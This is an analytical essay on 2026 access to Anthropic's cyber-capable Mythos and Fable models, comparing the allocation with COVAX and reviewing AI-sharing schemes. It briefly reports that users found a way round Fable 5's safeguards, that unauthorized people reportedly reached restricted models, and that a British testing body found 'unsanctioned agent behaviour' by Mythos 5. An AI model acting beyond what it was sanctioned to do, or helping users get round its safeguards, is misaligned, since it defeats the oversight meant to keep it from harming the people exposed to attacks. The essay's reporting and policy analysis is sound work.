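On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a press report that names 14 of the countries: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight countries in western Europe. All except India are high-income countries.

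Anthropic said it had looked for organizations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of the partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This approach is closer to the medical principle of protecting those at greatest risk than to how rich governments allocated vaccines in early 2021. But a private company made the selection, and the press report described the countries as friendly to the United States.

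### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards that blocked most security work, and anyone could use it.

Howard Lutnick's letter barring foreign nationals from both models reached Anthropic three days later, on a Friday afternoon. The ban covered even people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, so Americans initially lost access too. The order did not name the older Mythos Preview, and at least some early partners kept access to it, according to the technology news site Techzine. ENISA, which had not yet started, was told it could no longer join.

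The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials cited a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors would misuse the models. A former Defense Department cyber strategist writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that unauthorized people had also reportedly gained access to restricted models. Anthropic complied but disagreed that finding a way round the safeguards justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

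Critics suspected that the order stemmed from the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness and called it "simply cartoonish". Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

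The dispute may have affected how officials treated Anthropic, but it does not fully explain their concern. OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the administration. Yet later that month it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

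### How access returned

In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick allowed Anthropic on 26 June to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of whom were American. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. The table shows how access changed. Its September entries draw on Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Most of the others draw on Anthropic's announcements.

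| Date in 2026 | American organizations | Foreign organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 | Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and agencies | Neither |
| 1 July | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for approved organizations | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 still under discussion |
| Early September | Mythos 5.1 for approved partners | Mythos 5 for ENISA, but not 5.1 |
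| November | Fable 5.2 for the public, Mythos 5.2 for vetted applicants | Fable 5.2 for the public, Mythos 5.2 for vetted applicants |

The middle rows most resemble vaccine nationalism. Once the government decided the models were safe enough to use, American organizations got the stronger one first. Foreign access also lagged behind the legal change, much as COVAX's shipments from India resumed more than a month after India allowed exports again. ENISA received its invitation at the end of May but didn't begin testing Mythos 5 until around September.

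Negotiations, as well as the order, contributed to that delay. Techzine reports that ENISA and Anthropic spent months discussing what the agency could do with the model, and that ENISA may use it only for defence. The AI Office's new powers took effect during those talks and may have helped the EU, though the Commission publicly credited "constructive collaboration". A government with a smaller market and no comparable law could not have applied the same pressure.

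By late 2026 security teams could apply for models with fewer restrictions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic describes three levels of access, depending on the work and the type of account. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that organizations' access to that model through the company's verification programmes depends on vetting, not nationality. This is a clear improvement on June, although Anthropic still decides who passes.

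### What allies learned about dependence

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the order showed the danger of relying on American models. The leaders met in France while the order was in force, and officials discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced AI. Chatham House expected this to increase fears of a gap between countries inside the scheme and those outside it. RUSI reports that European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the summit but did not discuss the order with him, and that the meeting was inconclusive.

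US allies had already begun to look for alternatives. The European Commission had just announced a package to build up European technology, and a group of British companies planned a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". An academic paper summarized by the University of Surrey compares the situation with satellite navigation. Because the United States could deny others its GPS signal, Europe paid for Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The paper argues that unexplained restrictions on AI encourage the same expensive duplication, even by allies.

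The comparison with navigation systems is helpful, but it understates how hard a frontier model is to duplicate. A navigation system stays useful for many years, while a frontier model falls behind within months, and most allies have little compute to train the next one. RUSI expects many countries to rely more on open-weight models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Latin American countries have their own project, Latam-GPT. These models would protect a country from another sudden American order, but not necessarily from an attacker with a stronger model.

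### Which governments could test the models

In April, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published findings within six days, and security experts cited them widely. It also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release, alongside the US government and private groups.

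The order made no exception for foreign testers. Chatham House argues that shutting them out did nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis caused by AI and weakened the evidence every government would need in one. The British institute's later finding of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 supports this, because it is as relevant to Americans as to anyone else.

The institute's access became less certain even after the order ended. Anthropic left it out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, which was released in September, although similar American bodies took part. ITPro, drawing on a Financial Times report, says Anthropic had not explained the decision. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

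The shift does not appear to have been general. OpenAI let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra before release and gave ENISA access to both that model and GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Foreign testers' access therefore varied by company and by model version. The testing bodies reported to have had access were all American, British or part of the EU, so most governments had to rely on what those bodies chose to publish.

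The US government, by contrast, strengthened its position. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to let it examine their most capable models for 30 days before general release. When the restrictions ended, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access, an advance look at threat reports, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Early access puts the government ahead of other users, but unlike an advance order for vaccine, it doesn't reduce the supply left for them. It delays them only if the company makes them wait until the government has finished.

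### Poorer countries

None of the countries named in the June expansion was low-income. The list was incomplete and may have left out a low-income country, but there is no sign that any low-income government had Mythos for its own networks. In April, FinDev Gateway (2026), a website about financial services for poor people, noted that nobody yet knew whether the protection would reach small lenders and mobile-money companies in developing countries. Many of these lenders and companies could not afford to build similar defences themselves.

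Fable 5 was available worldwide from July. A bank in Ghana could use it to write reports or software, but its safeguards blocked much of the security work that the Glasswing partners could use Mythos for. A less capable model answered requests for that work.

Poorer countries benefited indirectly from Glasswing. When Apple or Google repairs a flaw, it can send the same update to every customer at almost no extra cost. A clinic in Malawi that installs the update gets the same protection as a hospital in Boston. Vaccine manufacturers could not do this, because each new person needed another dose. A programme limited to 200 organizations can therefore protect far more people than giving vaccine to 200 organizations would have, provided it includes the companies that make the most widely used software.

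This leaves out software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system or a local mobile-money service, and computers that are too old to receive updates or that nobody maintains. People who rely on those computers may even be worse off for a time, since a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which summarizes reporting by the news site Rest of World, warns that well-resourced organizations may become safer while everyone around them becomes more exposed.

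Later in the summer Anthropic made defensive use easier without handing over the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their software through a product called Claude Security, and that other security companies would build it into their services. It also announced $35 million in credits for work on free, open-source software, which should help poorer countries because they use a lot of it. But there was no equivalent of the AMC through which donors would pay for checks on the systems of ministries in poor countries.

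### Whether the order was securitization

If the order was securitization, as RUSI argues, someone must have declared a grave threat and an audience must have accepted it.

Lutnick claimed that the nation's security was in danger, but he did so in a private letter to one company. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In contrast, the leaders who said they were at war with a virus announced it on television.

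Many people accepted that the danger was real, and Anthropic had said so since April. On 22 June, with the order still in force, officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called for urgent action against hacking with advanced AI, as Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) reports. The order barred citizens of all these countries except the United States from the models. The other four governments could accept the threat and still object to the order, as Carney did.

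The procedure was unusually broad. According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one to cover every foreigner, and these models had not been subject to export controls before. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. RUSI points to the EU's AI Act, under which officials can also demand access to models, but on published terms.

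The order therefore fits the theory only in part. It was secretive and exceptionally broad, but it probably rested on an existing law, and it took effect within hours without anyone's acceptance. It is unclear whether wider resistance helped to end it, because officials credited Anthropic's work with them on the risks. RUSI has a stronger case about the executive order of 2 June. That order lets the government use a classified threshold to decide which models to examine, so outsiders cannot check the criteria, and it stayed in force when the ban on foreigners lapsed.

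### A tool that can also attack

The vaccine comparison has a serious weakness here, because a vaccine protects the person who receives it and is no use as a weapon. Canada could not justify holding more doses than it needed by arguing that Nigerians might use them to harm Canadians. A model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair them or help a thief exploit them, and its developer can't always tell which the user intends. The danger of offensive use was already real, as Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the US National Security Agency to use Mythos in operations against adversaries.

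There is therefore a safety case for withholding such a model, and it gets stronger as the number of users grows. Suppose each organization with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of letting an attacker use the model, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18 per cent with 200 organizations and 63 per cent with 1,000, and a leak is practically certain with 100,000. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced defensive tools. It could not give them all an unrestricted model and expect to keep it from criminals.

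The argument supports careful vetting much better than it supports the June order. The risk of a leak depends on how well an organization protects its access, and nationality is a poor guide to that. Under the order, a careless American company could in principle have kept Mythos 5, while Britain's testing institute and Anthropic's own foreign engineers could not. Officials may have reasoned that American organizations were easier to investigate and punish. That is a fair reason for caution about unfamiliar foreign organizations, but a weak one for excluding close allies that already share intelligence with the United States.

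A state that uses these models for spying also has a less respectable reason to withhold them, because foreign defenders could use them to repair flaws that the state wants to exploit. The administration did not give this as a reason, and the quick return of Fable 5 is little evidence either way, because Fable's safeguards blocked the relevant work. But no government had this motive for hoarding vaccine, and a government could easily present it as concern for safety.

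### Whether defenders should come first

The main reply to the safety case is that attackers will get an equivalent model anyway, so defenders need one first. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates that China's best models were three to eight months behind the American ones. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of the British institute thought open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind.

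If Strait was right, open-weight models would match the frontier models of early April between September and November. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around the start of that period, so because of the delay it may have missed nearly all of the head start that American companies had. These dates are rough because the gap between open-weight and frontier models changes, and they don't predict when attacks would begin. They still show why an 18-day ban could matter, and why the slow return of foreign access probably mattered more.

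The Council on Foreign Relations article concludes that as many defenders as possible should have these tools, even if some malicious users get them too. It cites open-source software, where publishing the code helps attackers find flaws but helps everyone else repair them. The argument is persuasive if defenders can act on what they learn. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to check each one, write a repair, test it and install it everywhere. Anthropic says that verifying and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

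So wide and immediate access could make things worse for a while, if it produced discoveries faster than anyone could deal with them. It was therefore sensible to start with the organizations that maintain the most widely used software, as long as the others got access before attackers caught up. Including foreign organizations from the start would have been even more sensible, since European banks and Indian power companies were going to face the same attackers.

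Access to Mythos may not be the poorest countries' first need. The University of Surrey paper argues that a country with limited resources gets more protection from spending on basic security than from training its own advanced model. That is surely right, but few poor countries were considering training one. The more relevant choice is between paying for basic security and paying for someone else's model to check their systems, and the two work best together. A ministry with a list of 500 flaws and nobody to repair them is much like a clinic that received vaccine in 2021 without the right syringes.

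## Proposals for sharing AI, tested against COVAX

Most countries will have to get advanced AI from abroad for years to come, and several groups have proposed ways to make that supply fairer or more dependable. COVAX's troubles suggest five questions to ask about each plan:

- Can rich members join and still buy for themselves?
- Will the money arrive before other buyers have taken the scarce goods?
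- Does the plan depend on one supplier, or on one government's permission?
- Will it share current systems or leftovers?
- Did the intended recipients help to design it?

### What governments and companies could share

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes three things that governments and companies could share. The first is the resources for building AI, such as compute, data and trained staff. The second is access to finished models. Donors could subsidize this access, companies could charge less in poorer countries, or developers could publish their models for anyone to use. The third is money from AI profits or taxes, which recipients could spend on whatever they needed most.

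The best choice depends on the donor's motive. A donor who wants economic growth in poor countries might pay for an AI service that advises farmers, or give cash. If the aim is self-determination, compute and training are better because they help countries build and regulate AI according to their own values. A subsidized American model leaves its users dependent on an American company. A government with geopolitical motives may welcome that dependence. It could offer access in exchange for support on export controls, or require recipients to follow safety rules. GovAI compares such a bargain to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

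Sharing could also affect the race to build more powerful systems. A country that trusts the leader to share the profits has less reason to take risks to catch up. But if the leader shares the technology itself, a country that had given up may decide it can now win. GovAI therefore wants donors to examine how each plan would affect competition, and perhaps to require checks on how recipients develop AI.

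GovAI also warns that a donor could break its promise. A country that had planned around free compute might then be worse off than if it had never received any. Conditions on the donation can do similar damage, such as requiring the recipient to use only the donor's cloud services or to promise not to build a competing model.

### How the main schemes would work

The oldest of the main schemes is the Frontier AI Collaborative, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed in 2023. Governments and companies would jointly build advanced models, or acquire them from developers, and distribute them to countries that would otherwise go without. The proposal was an outline, and nobody has set up the Collaborative, but the paper identified two difficulties that later plans share: poor countries might lack the means to use the models, and distributing them more widely could also spread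 their dangers.

ITS Rio's Global Alliance for Compute Power would be modeled closely on Gavi. Governments, foundations and technology companies would pledge money for several years at a time. The alliance would combine many countries' orders and supply compute through regional hubs, which would also train people to use it. Recipients would pay a larger share of the cost as they grew richer. At the panel that Digital Watch summarized, Fabro Steibel, who runs ITS Rio, suggested a division of work based on Gavi's, with one group managing the money, another deciding what to buy, and a third deciding how to share the compute.

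A UN advisory body recommended a Global Fund for AI in September 2024. The fund would use public and private money to run a shared pool of compute, where developers from low-income countries could train models, and to provide data and testing tools. In July 2026 António Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). More than 20 countries, including China, had by then nominated centres for a separate UN-supported network for building AI skills.

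The fourth scheme came from AI companies. On 17 June 2026, while the American ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in force, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked G7 leaders to support a US-led coalition that would shape international AI rules. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted members to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models and on chip trade, and wanted to exclude China. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that common safety standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports that Mark Carney agreed the United States could lead, but that the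 meeting produced no binding commitments.

None of these plans would stop rich countries from buying for themselves. The table gives the answers to the other four questions, with GovAI's options for comparison.

| Plan | Money ready early? | One supplier or government? | Current systems? | Recipients helped design it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidized access (GovAI) | Only if donors commit in advance | Yes, the provider can end it | Yes, if the company agrees | GovAI recommends that they should |
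| Cash from AI profits (GovAI) | No, profits come later | Less so, as recipients choose what to buy | Whatever recipients can afford | GovAI recommends that they should |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | No fund exists | Yes, unless it builds its own models | That is the aim | No, researchers wrote the outline |
| Compute alliance | Possibly, through bonds | Yes, American chip licences | Yes, if it can get new chips | In part, through a Brazilian institute |
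| UN Global Fund for AI | Still a proposal in July 2026 | Yes, for its compute | Compute, rather than finished models | In part, through the UN |
| US-led coalition | Members would pay for themselves | Yes, the US government | Yes, for members | Company heads proposed it to G7 leaders |

### Money and buying power

Letting rich members buy on their own would do less harm in the compute alliance than it did in COVAX. The alliance treats rich countries mainly as donors, so it wouldn't have to loosen its terms to attract them as customers. Cooper and colleagues recommended the same approach for COVAX's successor. But the alliance would still compete for chips with Amazon, Microsoft and other companies that have no reason to join.

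ITS Rio bases its case on Gavi's childhood vaccination programmes and does not discuss COVAX. Those programmes could get low prices with large joint orders because they brought manufacturers new business. Sellers of advanced chips in 2026 already have more customers than they can supply, as vaccine makers did in 2021. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI told Steibel's panel, "The problem is everyone needs more." The alliance could address this by paying for new data centres, as governments did when they paid for vaccine factories, but that costs far more than negotiating a discount.

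To raise money early, ITS Rio suggests "compute bonds", modelled on a facility that sells bonds to investors and repays them from governments' long-term pledges to Gavi. If donors promised $100 million a year for ten years, the alliance could borrow and spend about $810 million immediately at an interest rate of 4 per cent. This would be well worth the interest for vaccines in a pandemic but is less attractive for chips, because spending ten years' money in the first year would leave the alliance with outdated machines for most of the decade. Bonds would be more suitable for buildings and power supplies, which last much longer.

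Donors have promised much less so far. GovAI lists £80 million (about $100 million) that Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed in 2023, and $100 million for an American-led partnership in 2024. Canada and Britain have since backed an "equal compute network" with $10 million. Together, these commitments total $210 million. At their 2026 rate, the largest American technology companies spend that much on compute in less than three hours. The US export bank provided nearly $8 million in financing for AI purchases by low- and middle-income countries between January 2020 and September 2023.

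Promised money can also take a long time to arrive, as it did for the AMC. The UN fund was still awaiting recommendations almost two years after the advisory body proposed it. *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN account of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, describes public funding for AI as "a rounding error". The second Dialogue is due in May 2027. By then Guterres, the fund's most prominent supporter, will have stepped down after ten years as secretary-general. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the change of secretary-general critical for AI governance.

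### Whose permission the plans need

A compute hub in Brazil would need American chips, and the November 2026 rule requires a licence to send them there. The alliance could avoid the licence by renting computing power from Amazon, but then both Amazon and the US government could cut off its access. More money would not solve this problem, just as more money could not get COVAX's doses out of India.

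The coalition would depend on Washington even more directly. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that officials at the summit considered exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the American ban. Emmanuel Macron said that the ban had "clarified the stakes", because one government could choose to "turn off the switch", according to *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit* (Nusca, 2026). A coalition might make such decisions more predictable if it had published rules and gave members notice, but the US-led proposal doesn't yet include either.

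Britain's experience that autumn shows that a close alliance does not guarantee access to AI. In late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to stop giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), which draws on British and American reports. Officials said American companies' systems should be tested in the United States first. The companies complied, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. By 12 October the administration had reversed its decision. The interruption lasted only two or three weeks, but a poorer country without an intelligence alliance or a respected testing institute would have had much less influence over its length.

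The US government has its own "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies access to advanced models before public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty over who belongs to it. If American companies cannot tell how to qualify, foreign governments would be unwise to rely on a similar scheme that has no written criteria.

American allies have so far cooperated more on protecting AI than on sharing it. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which promises stronger protection against hostile actors stealing or illegally obtaining sensitive AI technology. The signatories include Japan, South Korea, Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate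 trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It could still make wider sharing more likely, because the United States may be more willing to supply countries it trusts to keep the technology safe.

China offers an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). A country that can use both American and Chinese systems is less exposed to a ban by either government, as countries with several vaccine suppliers were in 2021. But each government may ask for loyalty in return for access. Amodei's coalition would exclude China, and a recipient that joined it might have to give up Chinese chips or models.

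### Influence over design, and influence over supply

Poorer countries have more say at the UN than elsewhere because every state has a seat, but the UN doesn't make chips or frontier models. The coalition would include the government with the most control over both, and the coalition's terms would mainly reflect what that government and its companies wanted. WHO and COVAX faced the same problem, because the countries with the strongest claim to vaccines could rarely supply them.

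ITS Rio hopes to solve the problem with a board like Gavi's, where 18 of the 28 members represent governments and other interested groups, and nine are independent experts. This would give recipients a formal role but perhaps not much power, since a similar board gave the AMC countries little influence over COVAX's terms. Gavi's founding is also an imperfect model. By ITS Rio's own account, the working group that drafted Gavi's structure had to consult recipient countries but did not include them. It represented WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Rockefeller Foundation and drug manufacturers.

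Recipients might have designed these plans differently. A health ministry that had received doses without syringes would probably ask about electricity before accepting a donation of old chips. Old chips use more power for the same work, so they are least suitable for the countries that donors most want to help. Subsidized access to a current model avoids this problem because the computing happens elsewhere. But the subsidy would not cover the security models that companies restrict to vetted users unless donors also negotiated access to those.

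### Open-weight models and vaccine recipes

Critics of COVAX wanted countries to share vaccine recipes instead of doses. But a patent waiver would have left most vaccine makers without enough know-how to produce the vaccines. Publishing an open-weight model goes further in one respect, because people in another country can be running the model within hours without its developer teaching them how to make it.

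Open-weight models also avoid several of COVAX's weaknesses. A rich country can download as many copies as it likes without leaving fewer for anyone else. Nobody has to queue for the model itself, and no government can take it back. Recipients have no say in the original design, but they can retrain the model for their own languages and needs. GovAI notes that India's national AI programme plans to build local applications on open models.

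An open-weight model is still closer to a finished product than to a recipe. Companies rarely publish everything another developer would need to repeat the training, and few countries have the compute to do it. Recipients can therefore run and adapt today's model but must wait for someone else to publish the next one. GovAI warned in 2025 that rising costs or weaker competition could end the supply of good open models. China's draft export controls could also interrupt that supply.

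The main objection to publishing models is the risk of misuse, which has no real counterpart in the vaccine case. A developer that publishes a model cannot check who uses it or stop them, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. GovAI mentions cyberattacks, automated disinformation and help with biological weapons among the possible results. These harms could cross borders, so the poor countries that gained access might also suffer from them.

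Supporters of open models can reply that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what attackers already have. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, one more makes little difference. This is a good defence of releasing a model that matches one already available, but it doesn't justify releasing the first model at a given level of ability.

A delay before publication gives defenders time to repair software flaws. It helps much less with biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a software update for them. A reasonable policy would therefore depend on what a model can do. Publishing a model is probably the most dependable way to share it for translation, teaching or office work. Models that are unusually good at attacking computers or designing pathogens should instead be open only to vetted users, and defenders in poor countries need that access before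 equivalent models become public.

### Electricity, connections and skills

All of these plans assume that poor countries lack access to AI more than anything else. GovAI considers whether benefit sharing is redundant because companies will spread AI without it. In January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries, but about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection with which to use them. In sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023, compared with around 90 per cent in Europe and the Americas. One study of the region found that 47 per cent of people in towns had internet access, but only 12 per cent of people in the countryside did.

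Skilled people are also scarce, and many emigrate. GovAI cites a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were working there in 2022. Compute is of little use to a university whose best engineers have moved abroad, so a country may gain more from research grants that keep them at home than from spending the same amount on chips.

Price is also an obstacle for people who are online. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was more than a fifth of the average person's annual income in a low-income country. Subscriptions for a million people would have cost $240 million a year, more than the three donor commitments combined. GovAI suggests that companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, though people elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Free versions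 and open-weight models reduce the problem but usually have usage limits or running costs.

COVAX faced similar obstacles in a different order. In early 2021 most poor countries lacked vaccine, and their shortages of staff, money and freezers mattered more once doses arrived. With AI, many countries have faced the delivery problem first, and it will take longer to solve. UNICEF could fly in ultra-cold freezers, but a reliable power grid takes years to build.

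So for the general public in the poorest countries, a lack of electricity, internet connections and skills probably limits the use of AI more than a lack of access to frontier models does. But low use doesn't prove low demand. Senegal's COVAX doses arrived after public interest had faded, and people who wait years for useful AI have little reason to learn the skills it requires. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecommunications regulator, told Steibel's panel that the barriers were "compounding", because investment goes to places that already have capacity.

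Conditions also vary widely within countries, which national averages don't show. A bank in Accra or a hospital in Nairobi may have reliable power and trained staff, and may need a security model as soon as a bank in Frankfurt does. Rural electricity shortages are no reason to delay access for these institutions.

GovAI recommends starting immediately with basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for health, farming and education, because these carry little risk. This seems the best use of small sums, because a fibre-optic cable remains useful whichever company has the leading model, and a foreign government cannot take away a country's trained teachers. Unlike COVAX, a UN fund could budget for connections and training from the start, and buy compute first for the universities and ministries that already have people ready to use it.
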